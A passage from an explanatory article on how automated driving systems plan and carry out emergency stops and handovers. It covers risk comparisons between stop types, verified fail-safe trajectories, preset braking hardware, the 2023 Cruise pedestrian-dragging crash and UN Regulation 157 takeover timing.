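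| Stop on the shoulder with damaged sensors | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.00103 |

With working sensors, stopping on the shoulder is the better choice, even though getting there is five times as risky as braking in the lane. If damaged sensors raise the risk of the manoeuvre to the shoulder to 0.001, stopping in the lane is better by a factor of more than three. The two options are equal when that manoeuvre risk is 0.00028, so the ADS only has to determine whether the risk is above or below that figure.

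The choice also depends on how long the car will be stopped. With working sensors, the lane stop has the lower total if the car will be moving again within about four and a half minutes. With damaged sensors, that limit rises to 110 minutes. An ADS therefore needs some estimate of how soon help will come to make this comparison properly.

The same calculation works for driving on to an exit, which is a longer manoeuvre with a safer ending. Five minutes of slow driving at a risk of 0.00001 a minute, followed by parking somewhere with almost no hazard, gives a total risk of about 0.00005. That is lower than the risk of stopping on the shoulder, provided the car can keep going for five minutes.

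A constant hazard rate per minute is only an approximation. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, expect a stop to be less critical on urban and rural roads than on motorways, because other traffic is slower and drivers are more used to seeing stationary cars. They also warn that a shoulder may not stay safe as traffic changes.

A sum that counts only crashes also leaves out other harms. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) analysed publicly documented incidents in which stopped vehicles obstructed traffic, interfered with emergency services or made access harder for passengers and pedestrians. A car blocking the entrance to a fire station might be very unlikely to be hit and still be in one of the worst places to stop. The ADS would have to include such harms explicitly, and it is not obvious how to weigh minutes of delay to an ambulance against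 the chance of a collision.

### A hierarchy of stopped states

The calculation so far compares the options for one car on one occasion, whereas Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, start from the safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to put on the road. If that argument covers only driving inside the ODD, the vehicle needs a reliable way to avoid driving outside it, and minimal risk conditions provide one. Gyllenhammar and colleagues argue for a hierarchy of these conditions rather than a single one, because parts can fail in many ways.

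In Kröger and Brettin's summary, the proposal ranks conditions by how restrictive they are. The least restrictive might be to drive to a depot and park, followed by stopping at the next service area, on the shoulder and finally in the current lane. A car that has lost one of two duplicate power supplies might still be able to reach the depot. If the other supply began to fail on the way, the car would move down the list to the first option still possible.

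Whether a condition is acceptable depends on how often vehicles carry out the manoeuvre, how risky the stopped position is, and how quickly someone resolves the stop. In the invented example, a shoulder stop is safer than a lane stop, but shoulder stops can do more harm in total if they happen more often. Suppose a fleet makes ten lane stops and a hundred shoulder stops in a million hours of driving. The lane stops add 10 × 0.00031 = 0.0031 expected injury crashes, and the shoulder stops add 100 × 0.00008 = 0.008. The developer might then gain more by preventing unnecessary shoulder stops.

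Shortening a stop reduces risk most when the vehicle has stopped in a dangerous place. Cutting the stop from 30 minutes to 10 lowers the risk of a lane stop by about two-thirds, from 0.00031 to 0.00011. The risk of a shoulder stop falls only from 0.00008 to 0.00006, because most of its remaining risk comes from reaching the shoulder. A recovery team could therefore reduce risk more by going to cars in traffic lanes first.

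Even the best available stop may be unacceptable, for example on a long bridge with no shoulder. Kröger and Brettin suggest that the operational design domain (ODD) should probably shrink to exclude such roads, even if the car can drive them well when nothing is wrong. This seems to me like sound engineering, though it could rule out many useful roads.

### The consortium's list of conditions

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's 2019 document divides stops into "park vehicle", where the car leaves the traffic lanes, and "stop-in-path", where it makes a controlled stop in its lane or along its current path. After some failures, the car can still finish its trip, possibly at a lower speed or only on certain roads. Otherwise, parking is the preferred outcome, but the document lists conditions in which stopping in the path may be better or the only possibility.

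| Condition | Outcome in the list |
|---|---|
| Traffic keeps the car from the roadside until its reserve power runs low | Stop in path |
| Broken axle, or brakes or steering that do not carry out commands | Controlled stop in path, as a minimal risk condition |
| Several redundant sensors report conflicting information | Controlled stop in place, as a minimal risk condition |
| Many sensors fail at once, for example in an insect swarm | Stop in path, as a failure mitigation strategy |
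| The backup power supply fails after the main one | Stop in path, as a failure mitigation strategy |
| Sudden white-out, extremely heavy rain, or a flooded or blocked road | Stop in path, as a minimal risk condition |

The sensor conflict and the insect swarm have different labels because the consortium treats only the swarm as having incapacitated the ADS.

The list starts from the cause of the problem, while Gyllenhammar and colleagues' hierarchy starts from the end state. A list is easier to apply in the moment because an engineer can look up "broken axle". But it leaves out how often the fleet will use that answer and how long the car will remain where it stops. In extremely heavy rain, for example, stopping in the path may be sensible on a slow street, but on a motorway the rain prevents drivers behind from seeing the stationary car.

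The consortium acknowledged part of this gap and called for acceptance criteria on when a car should give up trying to park and stop in its path instead. Setting limits for the three factors in the hierarchy could provide such criteria. The consortium also recommends that a car always be able to make a controlled stop, including having enough power to brake from its top operating speed, and that it stay stationary afterwards even if the power fails.

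### Fixed rules or live estimates

Developers can build the choice into the software as a table of rules. Autoware's *Fail-safe*, part of the documentation for an open-source driving system, describes a module that selects a manoeuvre based on the abnormality and switches the vehicle to it. Engineers can read and test every rule, and show a regulator what the car will do if a given part fails.

But a table small enough to manage has to be coarse. Ten faults, five road types, four levels of traffic and three kinds of weather make 600 combinations. Adding every pair of faults brings the total to 3,300. Designers therefore merge rows and write each rule for the worst case it covers, so a car may stop in the lane when it could easily have reached the shoulder.

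The alternative is to estimate the risk while driving. Schneider and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, call their version dynamic risk management. The system continually monitors its surroundings and its own condition, assesses the current risk and its remaining capabilities, plans a response and carries it out. It can then respond differently on an empty road than on a busy one, instead of always assuming worst-case conditions.

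*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary driving. The framework adjusts the limits on the car's planned path to meet numerical risk targets. In the simulated case, a pedestrian may step into the road while another vehicle follows close behind the car. Braking hard lowers the risk to the pedestrian but raises the risk of a rear-end collision, and no fixed braking rule suits every gap and speed.

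A fallback often begins because the vehicle's information has become unreliable, which can make its risk estimates unreliable too. In the invented example, damaged sensors raise the true risk of reaching the shoulder to 0.001. If the ADS doesn't notice the damage, it will still use 0.00005 and head for the shoulder, at a total risk of 0.00103, when another fallback would have carried a risk of 0.00031. Schneider and colleagues say that more research is needed on the link between uncertain AI perception and risk estimates. They also point out that simple physical measures, such as the time left before a collision, ignore how road users react to each other.

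A blind stop needs no perception after the failure, but *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings should not be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre", even if it happens to end in a minimal risk condition.

A vehicle can choose its emergency stop before anything fails. *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that regularly works out the best emergency stop for its current surroundings and presets a hydraulic and mechanical system to perform it. If the electronics then fail, the system carries out the stop with no further sensing. The choice relies on data from when the sensors still worked and on a prediction of how the surroundings will change. Braking from 100 km/h at 4 metres per second squared takes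 about seven seconds, and another car could change lanes in that time. Presetting also does not help if the sensors had been wrong for a while before the failure.

An ADS can also combine fixed rules with risk estimates. A few rules could first remove options that the car should not attempt, such as crossing a lane on a side where the sensors have failed their checks. The ADS could then estimate the risk of each remaining option, which would always include stopping in the lane. The rules would sometimes exclude a shoulder that the car could have reached, but they would prevent an error in the risk estimate from sending the car across a lane it cannot see.

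## Planning and carrying out a stop

Once the ADS has chosen a type of stop, it has to work out how hard to brake and where the car will come to rest. The distance has two parts:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The first part of the stopping distance is the distance the car covers before the brakes take hold. This delay includes the time it takes for a monitor to confirm the fault, the software to respond and brake pressure to build up. At 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres per second, the car travels about 31 metres during a one-second delay. Braking then takes another 117 metres at a firm 4 m/s² or 233 metres at a gentle 2 m/s², for totals of about 147 and 264 metres.

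Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so slowing down early makes the stop much shorter. From 55 km/h, the firm stop takes only about 44 metres. When an ADS detects a possible fault, it can start slowing down before the monitor has confirmed it.

### Braking hard or gently

Hard braking shortens how long the car moves with impaired sensing, but it gives drivers behind less time to react. In the table, the car starts at 110 km/h with a one-second delay. A driver following at the same speed takes two seconds to react to its braking, then brakes at 6 m/s².

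| Deceleration | Distance to stop | Time to stop | Gap the driver behind needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 264 m | 16 s | 6 m |
| 4 m/s² | 147 m | 9 s | 24 m |
| 8 m/s² | 89 m | 5 s | 81 m |

A driver who keeps a two-second gap is 61 metres behind, which is enough for the first two rates but not the third. A driver 20 metres behind would hit a car braking at 4 m/s² but not one braking at 2 m/s².

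Gentle braking is dangerous for a different reason, which is that the vehicle may hit something it can no longer detect. Suppose the forward sensors fail when a stationary car is 150 metres ahead, and nothing else on board can detect it. If the self-driving vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², it stops about three metres short of the car. At 2 m/s², it hits the car at about 77 km/h.

The best braking rate depends on what is in front of the vehicle and behind it. If the rear radar still works, the ADS can measure the gap behind and brake as hard as that gap allows. Otherwise it has to assume that another vehicle is behind it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* reports an earlier simulation of a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with a vehicle behind it. The simulation varied the braking rate and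 the following driver's reaction time, and under its assumptions the stop could be unsafe.

Needless braking carries the same danger. In August 2024 Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, recalled the software in 1,194 vehicles because it could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind (*Software may cause unexpected braking*, 2024).

### Keeping a verified stop in reserve

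A car that starts planning its stop after a sensor fails has to plan with whatever sensing is left. Some planners avoid this by always having a stop ready. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, describes a layer of safety software that sits between the ordinary planner and the controls and goes through four steps in each planning cycle.

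1. **Predict.** For every road user it has detected, the software computes all the space that this road user could occupy over the next few seconds. It assumes that cars accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s², don't reverse, and change only into lanes that run in the same direction. If somebody breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for that road user.
2. **Plan.** The ordinary planner supplies an intended path, based on what the others will most likely do. The safety software keeps the first stretch of it and attaches a fail-safe trajectory, a timed path that brings the car to a safe state.
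3. **Verify.** The software computes the space that the car itself could occupy along this combined path, allowing for sensor noise and imperfect control. The path passes if this space never overlaps the space that the others could occupy at the same moment.
4. **Drive.** If the path passes, the car follows the first stretch and the cycle starts again. If no new path passes, the car drives the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle.

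The guarantee comes from the last step. If the car starts with a verified stop, then in every later cycle it either finds a new one or carries out the previous one, which already allowed for everything other road users might do. In Pek and colleagues' motorway example, the car is following another vehicle, and the reserve trajectory swerves onto the adjacent shoulder.

The method can verify only a few seconds ahead because the predicted spaces grow so fast. A car ahead that brakes at 8 m/s² is 4 metres behind its constant-speed position after one second and 36 metres behind it after three. If the software looked much further ahead, it would treat the whole road as potentially occupied and reject every plan. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), which extends the method to places the sensors cannot see, explains that a gentle reserve stop is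 more comfortable but makes the car more cautious in ordinary driving, because the stop takes longer and so needs a longer prediction. From 72 km/h, a stop takes 10 seconds at 2 m/s² and 3.3 seconds at 6 m/s².

The reserve trajectory should also end somewhere safe, since a train could hit a car that stops on a level crossing. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff require it to end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable area. They also calculate the last moment at which the car can still avoid a collision and start the fail-safe trajectory then, so that the system intervenes as late as possible.

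Pek and Althoff tested this on a BMW 7-series and on recordings of dense urban traffic. Some of the runs with the car used random steering and acceleration commands instead of a sensible planner. They concluded that it could prevent many accidents without making the car overly cautious. Recorded traffic can't react to the car, though, so it can't show how other drivers would respond to the interventions.

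A car that loses a sensor can follow the reserve trajectory for a few seconds with little new information, because the software made it while the sensor still worked. The car must still be able to track its own motion. But the proof covers only what the sensors had detected and what the assumptions allow. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects an obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. In the tests by Pek and colleagues, pedestrians accelerated at no more than 0.6 m/s². At that rate, a person starting from a standstill at the kerb covers 2.7 metres in three seconds, while a child who breaks into a run covers more.

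The proof also covers mostly lawful behaviour by other road users. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls this guarantee "legal safety", meaning the car never causes an accident as long as the others follow the traffic rules. The car can still be in a crash that somebody else causes.

Newer planners have kept the same rule and changed what surrounds it.

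- *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies it to hidden road users. The car acts on a "hopeful" plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step, wherever the hidden road users could have got to.
- *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) divides driving into separate behaviours and requires each one to supply both a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one.
- *SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to make driving decisions. A verifier works through the candidate actions until one passes, so a poor suggestion from the model costs time but should not cause a collision.

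In *SanDRA*, a fallback plan can end in a safe state other than a stop. On a motorway, for example, the vehicle can switch to a provably correct cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front. This works well when the original plan was bad, but it hardly works when the sensor that measures the distance is unreliable.

### Reaching the shoulder

An in-lane stop uses only the lane the car is already in. For a shoulder stop, the ADS has to find an empty stretch of shoulder that is long enough, find a gap in any lane in between, cross, and check the shoulder again before pulling onto it and stopping.

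Pulling over to the shoulder and stopping can take just over half a kilometre. Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h with one lane between it and the shoulder. It waits ten seconds for a gap, spends five seconds on each of two sideways moves, and then brakes at 3 m/s². It covers about 220 metres while waiting, another 220 while moving across and 82 while braking.

The gap needed to change lanes depends on the difference in speed between the vehicle and the traffic in the next lane. For example, the nearest car behind in that lane might be doing 100 km/h, with a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². If the ADS changes lanes at 80 km/h, the other car closes in by about 16 metres before the speeds match. If the ADS has already slowed to 50 km/h, the other car closes in by about 60 metres. A car that brakes before looking for a gap may therefore find none big enough.

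A car that enters the shoulder at 80 km/h needs 82 metres of clear space to stop, plus its own length and a margin. Slowing to 40 km/h while still in the lane reduces the stopping distance to about 21 metres, but the traffic behind then has to cope with a slow car.

A map can show that a shoulder exists and how long it is, but not whether somebody is changing a wheel on it. The sensors have to confirm that the whole length is empty, and a lorry in the next lane may hide part of it until the car is alongside. The ADS should therefore remain ready to stop in its lane until the sensors have confirmed that enough of the shoulder is clear.

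*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) gives a mathematical proof for a car that has to cross several lanes and stop at a chosen point on the shoulder, with three other vehicles around it. The proof shows that the car reaches the point without a collision, on the strong assumption that the other vehicles keep a constant speed. If they don't, a simpler controller is ready to take over, but the proof then shows only that the car keeps a safe distance from vehicles ahead in its own lane, not that it reaches the shoulder. Drivers on a busy motorway rarely hold a constant speed, so the weaker result probably applies most of the time.

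### What has to survive the failure

A stop needs brakes and, in nearly every case, steering, electrical power, a working computer and a network to carry the commands. Bagschik and colleagues cite earlier work on requirements for automated vehicles, which concluded that a fallback requires redundancy in every component it relies on, including the communication network. Two brake units that share a power supply both stop working if it fails, so each needs its own supply.

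Cruise sorted failures by how much the car could still do. A regulatory filing by Cruise (2024) lists five degraded states.

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Work normally until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under tighter limits and return to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that puts the driving task at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
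| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually on the secondary system and steer clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in its lane |

Each step down the table needs fewer working parts but leaves the car in a worse place. The table covers faults in the car itself, but not cases where a car with no faults misreads its surroundings.

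A stored plan can replace some of the duplicate hardware. The design by Pek and colleagues keeps the latest verified trajectory in a second memory, and the car follows it if the computer that produces the trajectories fails. They therefore argue that the safety software does not need a second computer of its own. The car still needs a working controller, brakes and steering.

The part of the system that orders the stop also has to keep working when the main driving software fails. Törngren et al. (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, proposed an architecture with one channel for ordinary driving and another for a safety supervisor, and discussed when the supervisor should take over. In 2019, Krook and colleagues designed a supervisor that switches from the ordinary planners to a safe-stop routine when the conditions for normal driving no longer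 hold. *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles* (2020) lists their work among the early uses of formal verification in this field.

Verifying a supervisor typically means checking every sequence of modes and events in a model of it. This can reveal faults such as a sequence that leaves the car with no planner in charge. It doesn't show that the stop will be free of collisions, because that depends on the traffic. The planner that keeps a verified stop in reserve deals with that part of the problem.

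*Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) derives the supervisor from the safety analysis that engineers already carry out under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics. The analysis lists the hazards, and the supervisor moves the car to the appropriate safe state when it detects one. A supervisor of this kind cannot cover hazards that the analysis missed. It uses a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions that the software runs through repeatedly. The researchers implemented it in an autonomous Renault Mégane.

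### A brake set before the failure

The preset hydraulic brake needs no working electronics after a failure. Ziehn and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and a year later Duerr and colleagues presented a method for choosing how hard it should brake. A container holds hydraulic fluid under pressure, and an adjustable valve determines how much of that pressure would reach the brakes. During normal driving, the car's computer readjusts this valve every 0.25 seconds. A steady electronic signal keeps a second valve shut. If the signal stops, the second valve opens and the car brakes at the rate the computer last set, between 1 and 9 m/s². A moderate force holds the steering at its current angle, but a person on board can overcome it.

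The computer has to choose the rate without knowing exactly when the failure will come. It starts with a forecast of how risky each point on the path ahead will be at each moment over the next ten seconds. The risk is high where another vehicle is likely to be, or on railway tracks. For a given braking rate *a* and failure time *f*, the car's position over time follows from the stopping-distance formula. The computer adds up the risk along that path, averages it over every possible *f* in the next quarter of a second, and picks the *a* with the lowest average:

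expected risk(*a*) = average over *f* of [sum over time of risk(time, position given *a* and *f*)]

In one example, the car has a vehicle close behind it and a crossing road ahead. The best braking rate is gentle enough for the driver behind but strong enough to stop the car before the crossing.

The valve takes up to 0.08 seconds to move. If the electronics fail during the interval, there is up to a 32% chance that the valve is between settings at that moment, so the calculation also includes the in-between rates.

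Doing this directly means repeating the calculation for every rate and every failure time. Duerr and colleagues instead keep running totals of the risk along the road, so the risk between any two points is one total minus another. This method gave the same answers as the direct calculation, within numerical tolerance, in about an eighth of the time. The speedup was similar on all three processors tested, including one in a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Reducing the computing power needed matters because the car may never use the brake.

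There is less evidence for the whole system. A Volkswagen Golf carried a prototype of the hydraulics, but the tests of the planning method used random risk patterns and a limited set of simulated traffic scenes. Duerr and colleagues also found a flaw at railway crossings. As the car approaches, the computer sets the brake harder and harder so that the car would stop before the tracks. When that is no longer possible, it switches to a gentle setting that would let the car cross. A failure around the moment of the switch could leave the car on the tracks. Duerr and colleagues suggest planning several intervals ahead to remove the problem.

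### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

All the designs described so far rely on a correct picture of the car's surroundings, at least up to the moment of failure. In San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi carried out a fallback based on an incorrect picture. Cruise's filing gives the fullest public account and includes a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both reports. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that Cruise commissioned the reports while trying to regain regulators' trust, and that the published technical report has many redactions.

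At about 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. The robotaxi was empty and in the lane nearer the kerb. When the light turned green, both set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
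| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer, at 31 km/h |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, with the pedestrian beneath it |
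| 3.8 | Her body resists the motion and a front wheel spins |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a degraded state, and the car begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The robotaxi dragged the woman about six metres, at up to 12 km/h, between its first stop and its final one. She survived with severe injuries.

Analysts disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that a collision may have been unavoidable, but also calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented it. At that moment the car was travelling at 8.2 m/s and was 6.55 metres from the point of impact. The stopping-distance formula gives a required deceleration of about 5.2 m/s² with no delay, or about 7.5 m/s² after a quarter-second delay. Stopping was therefore physically possible, but only if the system reacted almost as she landed. Koopman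 argues that the robotaxi had earlier warnings. It had tracked her as she came to a halt in the next lane, its camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her, and it had kept accelerating while she was crossing its lane.

The response of Cruise's software to a collision depended partly on where the impact was. After a frontal impact with a person, the car would make an emergency stop and stay put. After a less severe collision, such as a side impact, it would make an "outermost lane stop", pulling over to get clear of traffic.

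To locate the impact, the software used its record of nearby objects from just before the collision. The pedestrian was lying so close to the car that its lidars could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

According to Exponent, a map error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed where it was. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map, so the software rejected the position and looked for another further on. With either a correct impact location or a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still.

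Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash, so no fault monitor could have caught this. The software needed to locate her but did not need to recognise her as a person, since its collision response treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them.

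A check meant to catch mechanical faults ended the manoeuvre when it detected that the wheels were not turning as they should. Koopman notes that without this check, the car might have gone on for up to 30 metres.

A planner of the kind described by Pek and colleagues might have approved the same manoeuvre. It checks a path against the objects that the sensors have detected, and if none of them is a person in the way, it will readily approve a pull-over at walking pace. After a collision, detection is least reliable under the car and against its bodywork, where the person may be. An ADS that has just hit somebody and cannot find them should treat that as a reason to stay still.

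Koopman similarly concludes that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the car. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the robotaxi was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for their confirmation would have prevented the dragging. Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged a design that moved off so quickly.

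Waiting adds little risk. In the invented example used earlier to compare stops, a car standing in a lane had a risk of 0.00001 per minute, so waiting two minutes would add 0.00002, or one in 50,000. If moving would seriously injure anyone trapped beneath the car, waiting is better whenever the chance that somebody is there exceeds one in 50,000. Just after the car has hit what may be a person, the chance is surely far higher. Waiting would be riskier on a motorway, but the risk would have to be enormously greater to make moving the better choice.

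Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise did not point out the dragging to regulators the next day. Staff relied on a video to show it, but a poor internet connection hampered playback in several meetings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), a car could try to pull over when it should stay still after colliding with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise updated the software and stated that, with the update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. The report does not explain how the new software locates an impact or what it does when the location is uncertain, so it is hard to judge whether the update fixed the general problem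 or mainly this version of it.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a defect in how its cars respond after a crash. It estimates that without an update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, that would mean between one such collision every two years and nearly five a year.

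The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) gives two reasons: the recall addressed the defect, and Cruise had ceased operations and no longer had any of its driving software on public roads. Cruise therefore never ran the updated software in driverless service on the scale at which the original had failed.

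## Handing control to a person in the vehicle

How well a fallback user can take over from a level 3 ADS depends mostly on how much warning they get. ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) sorts system limits by how much time they leave for the takeover. A motorway exit is a long-term limit, which the ADS can announce well in advance. A construction site the ADS cannot handle is a mid-term limit, which leaves the person some time to take over. ISO regards mid-term limits as central to level 3. Short-term limits require an immediate takeover, and ISO associates them with level 2, where the driver should already be watching the road. If a sensor fails without warning, a level 3 user can face something close to a short-term limit.

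### The timetable in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies the timing of a handover in seconds. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The timing of the ADS's transition demand depends on the cause.

- For a planned event, such as the exit where the trip leaves the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds.
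- For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the ADS detects the event.
- For a failure that prevents the ADS from meeting the regulation's requirements, it must also come immediately on detection.

The ADS keeps driving after the demand. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it, for example when something is blocking the lane. The table shows the timing for a car that holds 110 km/h until the stopping manoeuvre begins.

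| Time since the demand began | What the ADS does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual warning, adds a sound or vibration, and suspends films and other non-driving activities on the car's own screens | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning and includes a vibration or other physical signal | 122 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a minimal risk manoeuvre if the person has not taken over | 306 m |
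| About 18 s | Comes to a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² from the tenth second | 422 m |

The regulation sets a minimum of ten seconds but no maximum, so the ADS can wait longer if the car is approaching a known boundary and has plenty of road left.

The exception is a severe failure, after which the ADS may start the manoeuvre at once. A severe vehicle failure is one that would also affect a human driver, such as a loss of power, brake failure or sudden loss of tyre pressure. A severe failure of the lane keeping system is one that involves an essential component, such as an electronic control unit. Manufacturers must declare which failures they class as severe.

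The failure of a single sensor does not count as severe unless something else also makes driving unsafe. A car that loses its forward lidar on a clear day would therefore normally have to give the person the full ten seconds and drive those 306 metres on its remaining sensors. A car with only one sensor that can detect a stationary vehicle ahead could hardly meet this requirement.

During the stopping manoeuvre, the ADS should aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s². It may brake harder very briefly, for instance to jolt the person into paying attention, or after a severe failure. Above 60 km/h, the regulation allows only systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre, which gives them a chance of reaching the shoulder. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the person must restart the car before they can reactivate it.

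These figures come from the version that took effect in January 2023. The summaries of four later supplements in *UN R157* (2022), from the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, mention no change to the timetable. A fifth supplement, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exclude lane keeping systems already approved under the UN's new regulation on automated driving. That regulation treats features with and without a fallback user separately.

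### Checking that somebody can take over

The ADS has to check that the fallback user is available before a handover is needed. Under Regulation 157, it must issue a transition demand if the user leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles their seat belt.

Attention is harder to measure than presence. The ADS has to look for signs such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the driving controls. To treat the person as available, it must have detected at least two different signs within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it immediately gives a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the ADS must issue a transition demand.

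These allowances can add up to 55 seconds. If somebody loses consciousness just after the system has recorded two signs that they are available, the ADS could take 30 seconds to class them as unavailable, another 15 to issue the demand and ten more to begin stopping. At 110 km/h, the car would travel about 1.7 kilometres in that time. This is tolerable as long as the ADS is working normally, because it is driving. The delay matters more if a sensor fails in the meantime, because the ADS then issues a demand to somebody who cannot respond, and the car drives in a degraded state for ten seconds before it begins to stop.

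Stricter criteria for driver monitoring could shorten that delay but would cause more false alarms. A camera that cannot see through sunglasses may class an alert person as unavailable, and a person who gets a false alarm every few minutes will probably stop using the system.

### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

The person can end a transition demand by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. They can also end it by taking hold of the wheel, provided the ADS confirms that they are attentive. The ADS checks the direction of their gaze or head, for example whether they are looking mainly at the road ahead or in the mirrors.

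Drivers can look at the road and reach for the wheel very quickly. In experiments by Gold and Bengler (2014), drivers given five seconds' warning first looked at the road after 0.7 seconds, and their hands reached the wheel after 1.5 seconds. With seven seconds' warning, these times were 0.9 and 1.8 seconds. A car at 110 km/h travels only 55 metres in 1.8 seconds.

A person who looked up from a magazine less than two seconds ago has had little chance to find out how fast the next lane is moving, whether a motorcycle is coming up behind, or why the car requested a takeover. Holding the wheel and looking at the road don't show that the person knows these things. If the ADS switches off as soon as it detects both, the person loses more than eight seconds in which it could have kept driving while they looked around.

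ISO divides the change in the driver's state into sensory, motor and cognitive parts. It also treats the period after the takeover as something to measure, including the time the driver needs to stabilise the car. Researchers can time a hand reaching the wheel to a fraction of a second, but they have to infer how well the driver understands the situation from what the driver does next, such as checking a mirror before changing lanes, braking harder than necessary or drifting towards a line.

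### What the takeover experiments found

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports one of the best-known experiments on short warnings. The researchers gave people in a moving driving simulator either five or seven seconds to take over, and compared the results with manual driving. They found that people with less time decided and reacted faster, but generally less well.

A fast takeover can therefore be a bad sign. A later warning forces everyone to hurry, so an engineer who compared two designs only by average reaction time might prefer the one that warns later. The comparison must also include how well people drive after taking over.

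Several early experiments found average takeover times between 2.1 and 4.1 seconds, and one recorded times of up to 8.8 seconds. All of these are within the UN's ten seconds, but people were under time pressure in most of this research. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton pointed out that little research covered more frequent, less urgent handovers such as planned motorway exits, and measured how long people take when they don't have to rush.

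Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* describes a simulator study of 26 men and women aged 20 to 52, conducted at 70 mph (about 113 km/h) with and without a distracting task. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. In the slowest case, the car would have travelled about 800 metres before the driver took over.

The slow drivers had no reason to hurry, so their times don't show that ten seconds is too short for an emergency. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, put the difference in the median at between 2.1 and 3.5 seconds, depending on how engaged people were in another task. The range of times does show that a design based on the average person will fail many others. The University of Southampton's announcement of the study, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), also recommends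 that designers consider the whole range.

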